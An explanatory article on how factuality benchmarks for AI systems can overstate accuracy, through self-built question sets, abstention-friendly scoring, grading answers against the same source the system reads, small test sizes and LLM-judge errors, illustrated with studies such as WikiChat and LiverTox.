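# How factuality benchmarks inflate accuracy: self-built test sets, undisclosed baselines and answers checked against their own source

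## What a factuality benchmark measures and how one is built

A factuality benchmark tests how often an AI system's statements are true. Evaluators ask the system a set of questions, compare its responses with answers or documents they trust, and report the result as a percentage. Companies quote these percentages when they sell products, and researchers quote them as evidence that a new method reduces false statements. The percentage depends on the system, but also on several choices the test's builders made before running it.

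In 2026, Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, reported on the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above Google's search results. It had tested them at the request of the New York Times and found that about 91% of those it could assess contained the correct answer. To interpret that figure, a reader would need to know what Oumi asked, where the correct answers came from, who or what marked the responses, how many questions were left out of the result, and how some other source of answers would have scored.

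Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, answers most of this. The questions and their answers came from SimpleQA, a public set of a little over 4,000 difficult factual questions. A language model, known in this role as an LLM judge, compared each overview with SimpleQA's answer. (Webb names it as GPT-5 in one passage and GPT-4 in another.) The breakdown covers 1,609 queries, well under half of the set, because Oumi kept only those where Google displayed an overview and Oumi could locate every cited passage. The 91% refers only to the fact in the question, so an overview that gave the right year and then added a false sentence about something else still counted as correct. When Oumi also required the cited passages to support every claim in the overview, the share fell to 39%.

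The comparison is the weakest part of Oumi's study. Oumi compared Google's AI Overviews with earlier ones and found that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google replaced one version of its Gemini model with the next. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that the study leaves open whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results.

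### The five parts of a test

A factuality benchmark has five parts. The question set is the prompts that evaluators give the system. The answer key holds the reference answers, or the facts that a good answer must include. The evidence source is the documents that a grader consults to decide whether a claim is right. The grader is the person or LLM judge who marks the answers. The baseline is another system, or the same system under a different setting, with which evaluators compare the result.

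In an invented example, a county museum builds an assistant that answers visitors' questions from the museum's own leaflets, and wants to report how accurate it is. A staff member uses a leaflet about a local bridge to write a test question asking what year the bridge opened. The leaflet gives 1931, so the staff member enters that year in the answer key. But the county council's minutes show that the leaflet is wrong and the bridge opened in 1932.

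The assistant finds the leaflet and replies that the bridge opened in 1931 and was the first in the county to use reinforced concrete. The grader marks the year correct because it matches the key. The key has no entry about concrete, so the grader checks that claim against the evidence source, which is again the leaflets, and finds the same statement there. For a baseline, the museum asks the same question of a general-purpose chatbot without access to the leaflets. The chatbot learned the date from the council's minutes and answers 1932, which the grader marks wrong.

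On this question the assistant scores one and the chatbot zero, although the chatbot is right about the date. Changing the test would change this result, even with the same assistant. If the museum had taken its answer key from the minutes, the assistant would have scored zero and the chatbot one. If it had given the leaflet to the chatbot as well as the assistant, making the chatbot a same-access baseline, both systems would probably have answered 1931 and tied.

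Real tests often combine some of these parts. When the expected answer is a single date or name, the key usually also serves as the evidence source. A test that expects answers several paragraphs long may have no key, in which case the grader relies only on documents.

### Factuality and faithfulness

The assistant's reply about the date was faithful but not factual. Factuality is whether a statement is true. Faithfulness, which some papers call groundedness, is whether a given document supports the statement, even if the document is false. A system that correctly repeats an error in its source passes a faithfulness test but fails a factuality test.

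An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model replies Paris. In a second example, the model's only source is its training data, which ends in September 2023. The model names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, which is faithful to that data but was false by the end of 2024.

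Sources also disagree. An AI Overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, and The Decoder reports that it drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. A grader could call such an answer supported or unsupported, depending on which page the grader opens.

Of the 4,876 claims in Oumi's data, 29% were in overviews that answered the question correctly but had no support in the cited passages, which gives a rough measure of the gap between the two properties. Webb calls unsupported claims hallucinations, a word that is easy to misread here because a claim without support in the cited passage may still be true. Support establishes truth only if the source is right. *WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports 97.3% "factual accuracy" for a chatbot that answers from Wikipedia, and states that it assumes Wikipedia to be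 factual.

### Systems that look things up and systems that do not

The museum's assistant is an example of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Such a system turns the user's question into a search query, fetches passages from a collection of documents, and gives the question and passages to a language model, which writes an answer from the passages. The collection, called the grounding source, can be a set of leaflets, a company's files, Wikipedia or the open web. A closed-book system retrieves nothing and answers from what the model retained from training.

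Retrieval gives a model access to recent and obscure facts, but errors can occur at each stage. The search can return the wrong passage, or the model can misread the right one. For example, an AI Overview asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, found the correct tourism website but named the Neuse instead of the Little River. When the search returns nothing useful, Semnani and colleagues note, the model tends to make up information.

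If a system is compared with a baseline and only one of them can read the documents the questions are about, the difference between their scores reflects access to those documents at least as much as skill in using them.

### Scoring short answers

Most short-answer tests follow the grading scheme of SimpleQA, which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024). The grader marks each response correct, incorrect or, if the model declines to answer, not attempted. A response marked not attempted is called an abstention. The scheme yields two accuracies. Accuracy over all questions is the number correct divided by the total number of questions, and accuracy over attempted questions is the number correct divided by the number attempted.

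If a model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 55 right, its accuracy is 55%, whether measured over all questions or only over those it attempted. If the same model instead declines the 40 questions it is least certain about, 5 of which it would have guessed correctly, it gets 50 right out of 60 attempts. Its accuracy over all questions falls to 50% and its accuracy over attempted questions rises to 83%, even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

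Published results show the same effect. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored models on 2,104 questions that the models had to answer closed-book. Four of OpenAI's models came out as follows:

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, attempted questions | Declined | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0% | 58.2% | 1.9% | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 64.3% | 13.3% | 59.7 |
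| GPT-4.1 | 51.5% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 52.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 49.6% | 67.6% | 24.2 |

o3 is more accurate than GPT-5 over all questions, but GPT-5 is six points more accurate over attempted questions. GPT-5 mini scores almost as high as GPT-4.1 in the second column of figures, though it answered fewer than a third as many questions correctly. The F1 score in the last column is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so it stays low if either of them is low. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a newer model, uses the same score because it makes abstention "neither free nor fatal".

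Other scoring rules treat abstention differently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test built for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses a scale from -100 to 100, on which right answers add points, wrong answers subtract them and abstentions leave the score unchanged. The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A model with 50 right answers, 2 wrong ones and 48 abstentions therefore has a hallucination rate of 4% (2 divided by 50) and an accuracy of 50%, not 96%. In autumn 2026 the lowest hallucination rate on the company's list was 4%, for a version of Google's Gemini 4, while the highest accuracy of any model was 68%.

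### Scoring long answers

A biography or a medical explanation can be right in most places and wrong in a few, so a single mark for the whole response is not very informative. *FActScore* (2023) set out the method that most later work has adapted. A person or a language model first breaks the response into atomic facts, which are short claims that each contain one piece of information. The grader then checks each claim against a chosen knowledge source, such as Wikipedia. The response's claim precision is P = S/T, where T is the total number of claims and S is the number that the source supports. The system's score is the average of P over the prompts it responds to, so this score also leaves out abstentions.

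*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the tool, spells out the assumptions the method needs. Whether the source supports a claim must not be open to debate, every claim counts equally, and the pieces of information in the source must not conflict or overlap. The Bob Marley Museum pages don't meet the last condition. Because every claim counts equally, a wrong dose in a medical answer lowers the score only as much as a wrong date of birth in a biography with the same number of claims.

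In *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) label claims as supported, unsupported or, when web evidence cannot settle them, undecidable. If a response makes 20 claims, of which 15 are supported, 2 unsupported and 3 undecidable, precision is 75% with the undecidable claims in the denominator and 88% without them. Whether to count them can affect how models rank. In the researchers' tests, the larger of two Llama models did no better than the smaller one. They attribute this to the larger model's more subjective statements, more of which were labelled undecidable.

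Precision alone also rewards saying little, a weakness that *FActScore* acknowledges. A system that writes four safe sentences can score 100%. Evaluators counter this by also measuring recall, which is how much of the information a reader needs appears in the answer. One version sets a target of K supported claims and defines recall as the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is then called F1@K. With K at 20, a response with 4 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and an F1@K of 0.33. A response with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1@K of 0.89. The evaluator chooses K, and a small K favours short answers.

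Another way to measure recall is to list the facts a complete answer should contain and count how many appear. This is harder to set up because someone has to write the list. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes recall as less studied, with most work still measuring precision. A high score for a long-form system is therefore probably a precision score, and readers should look for the number of claims per response beside it.

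### Tests in use, and why teams build their own

Researchers still run FActScore and SimpleQA, although both are now historical starting points. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) uses 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 495 FActScore biography prompts, 253 fact-seeking instructions known as Alpaca-Fact, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA (2022). *ElementCheck* (2026) draws on FastFact-Bench, which pools prompts from five older long-form sets. Newer tests for current models include SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions; the FACTS suite; and AA-Omniscience, whose current version has 3,000 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

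Although many public tests exist, a team can have good reasons to write another. Public tests saturate, because a question that nearly every model answers correctly no longer distinguishes between them. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed such questions from AA-Omniscience in October. Public tests also leak into training data, because developers train models on text from the web, where the tests are available. Bang and colleagues conclude that TruthfulQA has become saturated because it entered training data, and they also found wrong answers in its key. Other tests go out of date. In 2023, Semnani and colleagues wanted to test a chatbot on recent events, but they found that an established set of conversations about Wikipedia topics contained only material that the language models of the day had already seen in training.

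Many public tests also omit the subject a team cares about. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wanted to know how chatbots handle topics such as voter identification and asylum support, where the rules can differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff wrote 22 questions, put them to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, marked the responses by hand, and published the questions with their own benchmark answers. AI Seer, a company in Singapore, built a test of whether legal citations support the claims attached to them and announced in October 2026 that its product had scored 98%. The product got 88 of 90 cases right, so one more error would have lowered the score by more than a percentage point.

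Full Fact tested other organisations' products, whereas AI Seer tested its own. A team testing its own system chooses the questions, answer key, evidence source, grader and baseline, and has an interest in showing that the system succeeds. In a narrow field it may also have few documents to choose from, so the ones its system already reads can be the only convenient source of questions, answers and evidence for checking claims.

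## The arithmetic of checking answers against the grounding source

When a grader checks a system's claims against the same source the system was grounded in, the reported accuracy is the share of claims that the source supports. This usually differs from the share that are true, and the difference can be calculated with simple algebra.

Let R be the share of a system's claims that the source supports, which is its claim precision, and let A be the share that are true. P(…) stands for the share of all the system's claims that fit the description in brackets. Supported claims can be true or false, and true claims can be supported or unsupported, so

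R = P(supported and true) + P(supported and false)

A = P(supported and true) + P(unsupported and true)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

R − A = P(supported and false) − P(unsupported and true)

The first term raises the reported figure, because the system gets credit for repeating the source's errors. The second lowers it, because the system gets no credit for a correct answer when the source omits the fact or has it wrong. In the museum example, the assistant's answer of 1931 falls under the first term and the chatbot's answer of 1932 falls under the second.

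### Why a closed-book baseline loses more

A system that writes its answers from the source makes few claims that the source doesn't contain. Some systems, such as WikiChat, also check each claim their language model drafts and delete unsupported ones. This removes any true but unsupported claims before grading, which leaves the second term close to zero. A closed-book baseline learned from a much wider range of text, so it can make many true claims that the source doesn't support.

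Medical researchers call a related problem incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it arises when the test under study forms part of the reference standard, for example because doctors used the test's result to reach the diagnosis. The test then appears more accurate than it is. In same-source checking, the system's answers and the verdict share the same errors because they come from the same documents, although the answers don't feed into the verdict.

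In an invented example, a grounded system and a closed-book baseline each make 100 claims. The source supports 97 of the grounded system's claims and 66 of the baseline's. For both systems, 3% of the supported claims are false because the source is wrong. One of the grounded system's 3 unsupported claims is true, as are 17 of the baseline's 34.

| Claims out of 100 | Grounded system | Closed-book baseline |
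|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | 94.1 | 64.0 |
| Supported and false | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Unsupported and true | 1.0 | 17.0 |
| Unsupported and false | 2.0 | 17.0 |
| Reported as accurate (R) | 97.0 | 66.0 |
| Actually true (A) | 95.1 | 81.0 |

The reported gap is 31 points, but the true gap is about 14. Most of the distortion arises because checking against the source lowers the baseline's score by 15 points, while it raises the grounded system's score by only 1.9. The two values of R are close to the 97.3% and 66.1% that Semnani and colleagues report for WikiChat and GPT-4, but the other figures are made up, and the true gap depends on them.

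### How many unsupported claims are true

The result depends most on the assumption that half of the baseline's unsupported claims are true. *FActScore* includes a small check of this, in which researchers searched the whole web for 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support. They found support for 3. If only 10% of the baseline's unsupported claims were true, the true gap in the example would be about 28 points, slightly below the reported 31. But the researchers chose only people with Wikipedia pages, which makes Wikipedia's coverage look better than it would for subjects in general.

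In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. An LLM judge then checked a random sample of the claims against evidence, which supported 68.4% of them, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%. Even if every verdict is right, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 99%, depending on how many of the unsettled claims are true.

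Saeed and Razniewski checked claims about subjects with no Wikipedia article against a selected group of websites, which supported 57.6% of the claims and contradicted 0.6%. A grader limited to Wikipedia would have marked many true claims unsupported. One article in the collection, on the annual meeting of a computational linguistics association, yielded ten claims. Wikipedia supported four of them, and the websites supported five of the other six. The researchers picked this article as a demonstration, so it can't represent the average, but it shows how much the verdict can depend on which source the grader uses.

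The share of supported claims that are false is also hard to measure. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) found that about 27% of the claims it examined in the main text of Wikipedia biographies had no support in their cited sources. That is far more than 3%, but it counts unsupported claims, which are not necessarily false.

### When the bias vanishes or reverses

The next table varies two assumptions in the example. The reported gap stays at 31 points throughout.

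| Assumption | Grounded system, true | Baseline, true | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the baseline's unsupported claims is true | 95.1 | 64.0 | 31.1 |
| 10% of them are true | 95.1 | 67.4 | 27.7 |
| 50% are true (the original example) | 95.1 | 81.0 | 14.1 |
| All of them are true | 95.1 | 98.0 | −2.9 |
| 50% are true, and 20% of the grounded system's supported claims are false | 78.6 | 81.0 | −2.4 |

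The comparison is unbiased whenever R − A is the same for both systems. This is always true if the source is complete and free of errors, because both terms are then zero. It can also happen by coincidence, as it very nearly does in the first row, where the source's errors inflate each system's figure by about 2 points.

In the last two rows the baseline is more accurate than the grounded system, although its reported score is 31 points lower. The source in the fourth row is mostly correct but leaves out a lot. The source in the fifth row contains many errors, which the grounded system copies. The baseline repeats these errors only if it picked them up elsewhere, so its share of claims that are false but supported by the source can stay at 3%.

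Checking against a single source can also understate a system's lead. Suppose a third system searches the open web, but the grader consults only Wikipedia. Wikipedia supports 75 of the system's 100 claims, though 3% of those 75 are false, and 22 of the other 25 are true. About 95% of the system's claims are therefore true, which puts it 14 points ahead of the original baseline, but the reported lead is 9 points. *FActScore* used this arrangement when it graded PerplexityAI, a search-based product, against Wikipedia. The researchers examined 30 of the facts marked unsupported and attributed 23% of them to contradictions visible only from the page as a whole, often because the page omitted something it should have mentioned if it were true. Inferring that a claim is false from such an omission is reasonable for an actor's best-known film, but less so for a donation to charity, which was one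 of their cases.

### Questions the source cannot answer

So far the calculation has concerned the claims a system makes on a given set of questions. If the question set also comes from the source, the test leaves out every question that the source can't answer. Let c be the share of users' questions that the source can answer, A(in) the system's accuracy on those questions, and A(out) its accuracy on the rest. Then

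accuracy in use = c × A(in) + (1 − c) × A(out)

If the source covers 60% of the questions users ask, and a system answers 95% of those and 60% of the rest correctly, its accuracy in use is 57% + 24% = 81%. A test written from the source in effect includes only questions the source covers, so the system scores 95% on it.

This can change a comparison even when the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose a closed-book baseline answers 80% of each kind of question correctly. It trails the grounded system by 15 points on the test but by only one point in use. If the source could answer fewer than 57% of users' questions, the baseline would be more accurate.

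The grounded system might instead decline every question its source doesn't cover. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted would then be 95% both on the test and in use, but its accuracy on all questions in use would be 57%. Declining may well be the safer design, but readers can judge that only if the developers report how often the system declines.

Few studies estimate c. Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026) report in *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* that their system found relevant material for all 25 test questions, which they had chosen partly to test retrieval from its source, the LiverTox database. In WikiChat's user study, where participants picked their own topics, six complained that WikiChat had not directly answered some of their requests, and Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia lacked the information.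 Saeed and Razniewski found Wikipedia articles for 56.7% of the subjects that GPT-5-mini raised. Because the model, not users, chose those subjects, the figure is at best a rough guide to c for a general-purpose assistant that relies on Wikipedia.

### What a small test can rule out

Self-built tests are often short, and a short test with no errors is weaker evidence than it looks. If a system's true error rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n questions is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

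p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Rao and colleagues saw no hallucinations from their retrieval-based systems on 25 questions, a result that is compatible with an error rate of up to 11.3% at 95% confidence. A system that gets one answer in nine wrong would answer all 25 correctly about one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of questions approximates this upper bound. A hundred questions without an error lower it to about 3%, and getting it below 1% takes 299 questions.

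The same reasoning applies to results with a few errors. AI Seer's product made 2 errors in 90 cases, so the upper bound on its error rate is about 7%.

Repeating questions adds little information. If four systems answer the same 25 questions from the same retrieved passages, their 100 responses are likely to succeed or fail together, so they are weaker evidence than responses to 100 separate questions. The bound also applies only to questions like those in the test. If all the test questions came from the source, the bound places no limit on errors on questions from outside it.

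The 11.3% bound also assumes that the grader notices every error. If the grader catches only a share s of them, the bound becomes 11.3% divided by s, which is 23% for a grader that catches half and 56% for one that catches a fifth. A share as low as a fifth is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an LLM judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions and put its recall at about 0.2, measured over types of failure. In one batch the judge reported no failures at all. According to the paper, a reported rate of 0% places no limit on the true rate until people have independently checked some of the responses.

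### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If a team knows how often its grader errs, it can correct the score. The correction uses two rates. Sensitivity, q1, is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity, q0, is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If θ is the true accuracy, the share of answers that the grader accepts will on average be

p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

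Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. In the paper's main example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If that judge accepts 60% of a system's answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%. If it accepts 81%, the corrected accuracy is 85%. The raw score is too high for the weaker system because the judge accepts 30% of its many wrong answers, and too low for the better one because the judge rejects 10% of its many correct answers. With these rates, the two errors cancel out at a true accuracy of 75%.

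In practice the team has to estimate both rates by having people mark a sample of the same answers, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge accepts 81% of 500 answers, and people have marked 200 others, half of them correct. The raw score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The corrected score of 85% has a margin of about 10 points, by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. Adding test questions without more human marking could never bring that margin below about 9 points.

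The correction recovers the verdict the human markers would have given. If they too consulted the grounding source, the correction gives a better estimate of R but does not remove the difference between R and A.

### Whether errors cancel in a ranking

A benchmark's builders can accept all of this and still defend their ranking of the systems. In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) defend a ranking based on a set of 57,750 engineering questions. GPT-5 Mini wrote both the questions and the reference answers, and three LLM judges scored seven models against those answers on a sample of more than 5,000 questions. The researchers argue that the benchmark measures relative performance, and that systematic errors in the reference answers "affect all models equally" and so do not distort rankings.

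For many tests this is nearly right. Suppose the key is wrong on a share w of the questions. Let a1 and a2 be the accuracies of two systems on the remaining questions, and let m1 and m2 be the chances that each gives the same wrong answer as the key when the key is wrong. The difference between their scores is

(1 − w) × (a1 − a2) + w × (m1 − m2)

If both systems are equally likely to match the key's errors, the second part is zero, and the better system still leads, but by slightly less than it should. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), which tests whether models understand the efficiency of code, supports this with a simulation that corrupted 15% of the labels and compared 45 pairs of models. Treating the label errors as separate for each model overstated the uncertainty in the gap between two models by a factor of two to three, because a wrong label that all models share largely cancels out when their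 scores are subtracted.

Corrected image-recognition tests give similar results, with exceptions. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), accepting corrected labels raised the score of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%, but the order of the models changed much less. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.90 between the old and new rankings. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected a test that asks whether an object appears in a picture. Rankings by precision and by recall stayed roughly the same, but some models with the best F1 scores fell to the bottom. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that rankings changed drastically on the images whose labels needed correcting. These tests are fairly favourable to the argument that rankings hold up despite errors in the answer key, because no model could look up the documents behind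 the key.

When one system reads the source that supplied the key and the other doesn't, m1 and m2 are no longer alike. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of questions. On the questions where the key is correct, the grounded system is right 80% of the time and the baseline 85%. Where the key is wrong, the grounded system repeats the error 90% of the time, because it has read the same document, and the baseline does so 5% of the time. The grounded system scores 81% and the baseline 77%, so the less accurate system comes first. If the baseline is also right on 85% of the questions with a faulty key, its true accuracy is 85%, while the grounded system's is at most 73%. The defence therefore holds only if the key's errors are unrelated to the systems under comparison.

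The same condition applies to graders. A grader with the same sensitivity and specificity for every system narrows the gaps between scores but keeps the systems in the same order, as long as it does better than chance. In the example with 100 claims, the source acts as the grader, and its error rates differ between the systems. It supports 99% of the grounded system's true claims but only 79% of the baseline's. Correcting both scores with one set of rates would increase the error. With the grounded system's rates, the baseline's score would fall from 66% to 17%, although its true accuracy is 81%.

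*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Two LLM judges, both much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma, put Gemma 12 to 13 points behind. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models widened that false deficit to 22 points with one judge and 33 with the other. With separate error rates for each model, the same formula gave a margin of error too wide to show which model was more accurate. Another method, also based on separate human marking for each model, got the order right but overstated Gemma's lead, at about 14 points.

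None of the seven models in the ERI test looked anything up, but some may have been more likely than others to share the mistakes in the reference answers. GPT-5 came first, with 4.48 points out of 5, and it comes from the same company as the model that wrote those answers. It may simply be the best of the seven, or it may tend to make the same errors as that model, and the ranking doesn't show which. The three judges differed in strictness by similar amounts for every model, which is good evidence that the choice of judge did not affect the order. However, they all used the same reference answers, so their agreement can't reveal errors in those answers.

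Naser and colleagues also try to estimate the maximum share of reference answers that are wrong. They reason that strong models would answer those questions correctly and lose marks, and they find that strong models scored low on only 1.7% of questions. But a strong model that made the same mistake as the reference would score well, so the true share could be higher than 1.7%. They plan to have experts check a sample of the answers against engineering codes and standards, which would measure the errors directly.

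## Studies that ground and grade from one source

Three studies of systems that answer from documents checked the answers against the same source the systems used. Semnani and colleagues at Stanford built WikiChat in 2023 to answer from Wikipedia. In *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models*, Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a European guideline on treating hepatitis C and asked it questions about the disease. Rao and colleagues connected four language models to LiverTox, a US National Institutes of Health database on liver injury from medicines.

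Each team compared its system with a model that had no documents and reported a large gain. Accuracy rose from 66.1% to 97.3% with WikiChat and from 43% to 99% with the hepatitis C guideline. In the LiverTox study, graders found several false statements from the model without documents and none from the systems with documents. All three teams drew their questions from the source their system read and graded the answers against that same source.

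| | WikiChat | Hepatitis C study | LiverTox study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Conversations about 60 Wikipedia articles, with GPT-4 playing the user | 20, by two liver specialists, to cover the guideline | 25, by three liver specialists |
| Graders | Crowdworkers, with the researchers rechecking some verdicts | The same two specialists | The same three specialists |
| Evidence source | Wikipedia | The guideline | LiverTox |
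| Main baseline | GPT-4 without documents | GPT-4 Turbo without documents | GPT-4o without documents |

### Where the questions came from

Semnani and colleagues chose 20 Wikipedia articles from each of three groups: the most viewed, those with fewer than 1,000 views, and the most edited in the first four months of 2023. GPT-4 played a user who had seen only the article's title and first sentence. It talked to each chatbot for five turns per article, which gave 60 conversations and 300 replies per chatbot. The researchers graded 5,974 claims in all.

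The simulated user could move on to related subjects, but every conversation began with a topic that Wikipedia covers. Even so, WikiChat found no relevant information in Wikipedia on 12.7% of turns. The share was 1% for popular topics and 18% to 19% for obscure and recent ones. On those turns WikiChat starts from the reply "Sorry, I'm not sure", which contains no factual claims and so doesn't affect its accuracy score. A last step rewrites the reply to suit the conversation, which can hide the fact that WikiChat found nothing relevant. When the user asked what ethical dilemmas the characters in the film *M3GAN* face, WikiChat replied that the film does raise ethical questions about AI, but that it didn't want to spoil the plot.

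In a smaller test, the researchers randomly assigned 40 participants to WikiChat or GPT-4 and asked each to discuss a recent topic of their choice for five turns. Wikipedia supported 97.9% of WikiChat's claims and 42.9% of GPT-4's. Participants' ratings of the replies were much closer, at 3.8 and 3.4 out of 5, and Semnani and colleagues found that people who liked GPT-4's replies had often missed the errors in them. Six participants complained of missing answers, but the researchers concluded that WikiChat "was right in giving no information" because Wikipedia had none. That is correct as a judgement of faithfulness, but those participants still didn't get an answer, which the 97.9% figure doesn't measure.

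In the hepatitis C study, two specialists wrote ten questions on the guideline's main text, five on its tables and five on clinical cases. Kresevic and colleagues describe the questions as representative of every section of the guideline, which does not make them representative of what doctors ask. They also tried some questions that the European guideline does not address, supplying the American guideline instead. A tool in a clinic would need a way to choose between the two guidelines.

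Rao and colleagues limited their test to well-known drugs with long LiverTox entries, so graders would have a thorough reference. This makes the grading more reliable but leaves out newer drugs with short entries, on which the researchers say retrieval might do less well. They also used only generic drug names. When their system recognises a drug's name in a question, it searches only that drug's entry, so a brand name could have sent it to the wrong passages.

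### What counted as an error

Semnani and colleagues define a chatbot's factual accuracy as the percentage of its claims supported by its "knowledge corpus", which here is Wikipedia. GPT-4 split each reply into claims, and three crowdworkers compared each claim with five passages from Wikipedia. When the crowdworkers found too little information to decide, the researchers searched the rest of Wikipedia, which kept the chatbot from losing credit for supported claims that the five passages didn't cover. But nobody looked outside Wikipedia, so a true claim that Wikipedia omits still counted against the chatbot.

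This probably lowered GPT-4's score more on some topics than on others. Its training data ended before the recent events, and it often made things up. It described the men's final of the 2023 Australian Open as a match between "Player A and Player B", and it told one participant that *Reality*, a film about a whistleblower, was set in a virtual reality game. A wider evidence source would have supported few claims like these.

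Claims about obscure topics are harder to judge because Wikipedia covers those topics less. It supported 56% of GPT-4's claims about them, and some of the other 44% may be true. *FActScore* checked a small sample of claims that Wikipedia didn't support and found that few had support elsewhere on the web. If the same was true in WikiChat's test, most of its measured lead over GPT-4 is real, although the study did not directly measure how much.

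WikiChat's filter deletes unsupported claims from GPT-4's drafts, but it checks each claim against only two passages. On popular topics, 80% of the drafted claims passed. When GPT-4 answered alone, from the same prompt, graders found support in Wikipedia for 95% of its claims on these topics. The two figures come from different conversations, but the difference suggests that WikiChat deletes many claims that Wikipedia supports. Those deletions make its answers less complete without lowering its accuracy score.

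In the hepatitis C study, the specialists gave an answer one point if it was completely accurate according to the European guideline and none otherwise. They classed all 124 inaccurate answers as hallucinations, and described 112 of them as conflicting with the facts. However, the baseline received only the questions, with no mention of the guideline. If GPT-4 Turbo gave an American recommendation that differed from the European one, the graders could mark it wrong even though a doctor in the United States would accept it. Kresevic and colleagues don't report whether this explains any of the baseline's 57 errors.

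Rao and colleagues had the broadest definition of an error. A statement counted as a hallucination if it contradicted LiverTox, invented an association or was simply absent from LiverTox. Their published examples from GPT-4o without documents include:

| Drug | GPT-4o's statement | The graders' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Phenytoin | Has a likelihood score of D | The score is A |
| Duloxetine | Has a score of C, with injury typically starting within 1 to 3 months | The score is B, and injury starts within 1 to 6 months |
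| Ketoconazole | The risk of injury depends on the dose | The injury is idiosyncratic, meaning that it does not depend on the dose |
| Amiodarone | Long-term use can lead to liver cancer | Fabricated association |
| Nitrofurantoin | Cirrhosis may occur, particularly with prolonged exposure | Fabricated association |

The likelihood scores are LiverTox's own ratings of how probable it is that a drug injures the liver, so they should be checked against LiverTox. The statement about nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, is a medical claim, and other sources give it some support. The review article *Nitrofurantoin* describes chronic hepatitis from the drug that can lead to cirrhosis or death, and mentions a hypothesis that prolonged treatment raises the risk of liver damage. But *Nitrofurantoin-induced liver injury* compared 11 patients who had taken the drug for at least six months with 10 who had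 taken it for less time, and found no association between longer use and injury that lasted more than a year. Twenty-one patients are too few to settle the question, but GPT-4o's statement looks disputed rather than fabricated.

This is one example, and the others may all be real errors, but it shows how the graders' rule can count a gap in LiverTox as an error by the closed-book baseline.

### What the baselines could read

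WikiChat's results vary greatly by topic. The first four columns of figures below give the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported. The last column is the overall percentage multiplied by the number of claims per turn.

| Chatbot | Popular | Obscure | Recent | All | Claims per turn | Supported claims per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiChat, using GPT-4 | 98.8 | 94.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
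| WikiChat, using LLaMA | 95.2 | 87.1 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Atlas | 90.6 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 88.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 alone | 94.9 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 66.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

WikiChat led GPT-4 by 4 points on popular topics and 51 points on recent ones. The average lead of 31 points depends on the mix of topics, and would have been about 4 points if all 60 articles had come from the most-viewed group. Semnani and colleagues deliberately included obscure and recent topics because language models already handle familiar ones well, and they reported the results for each group.

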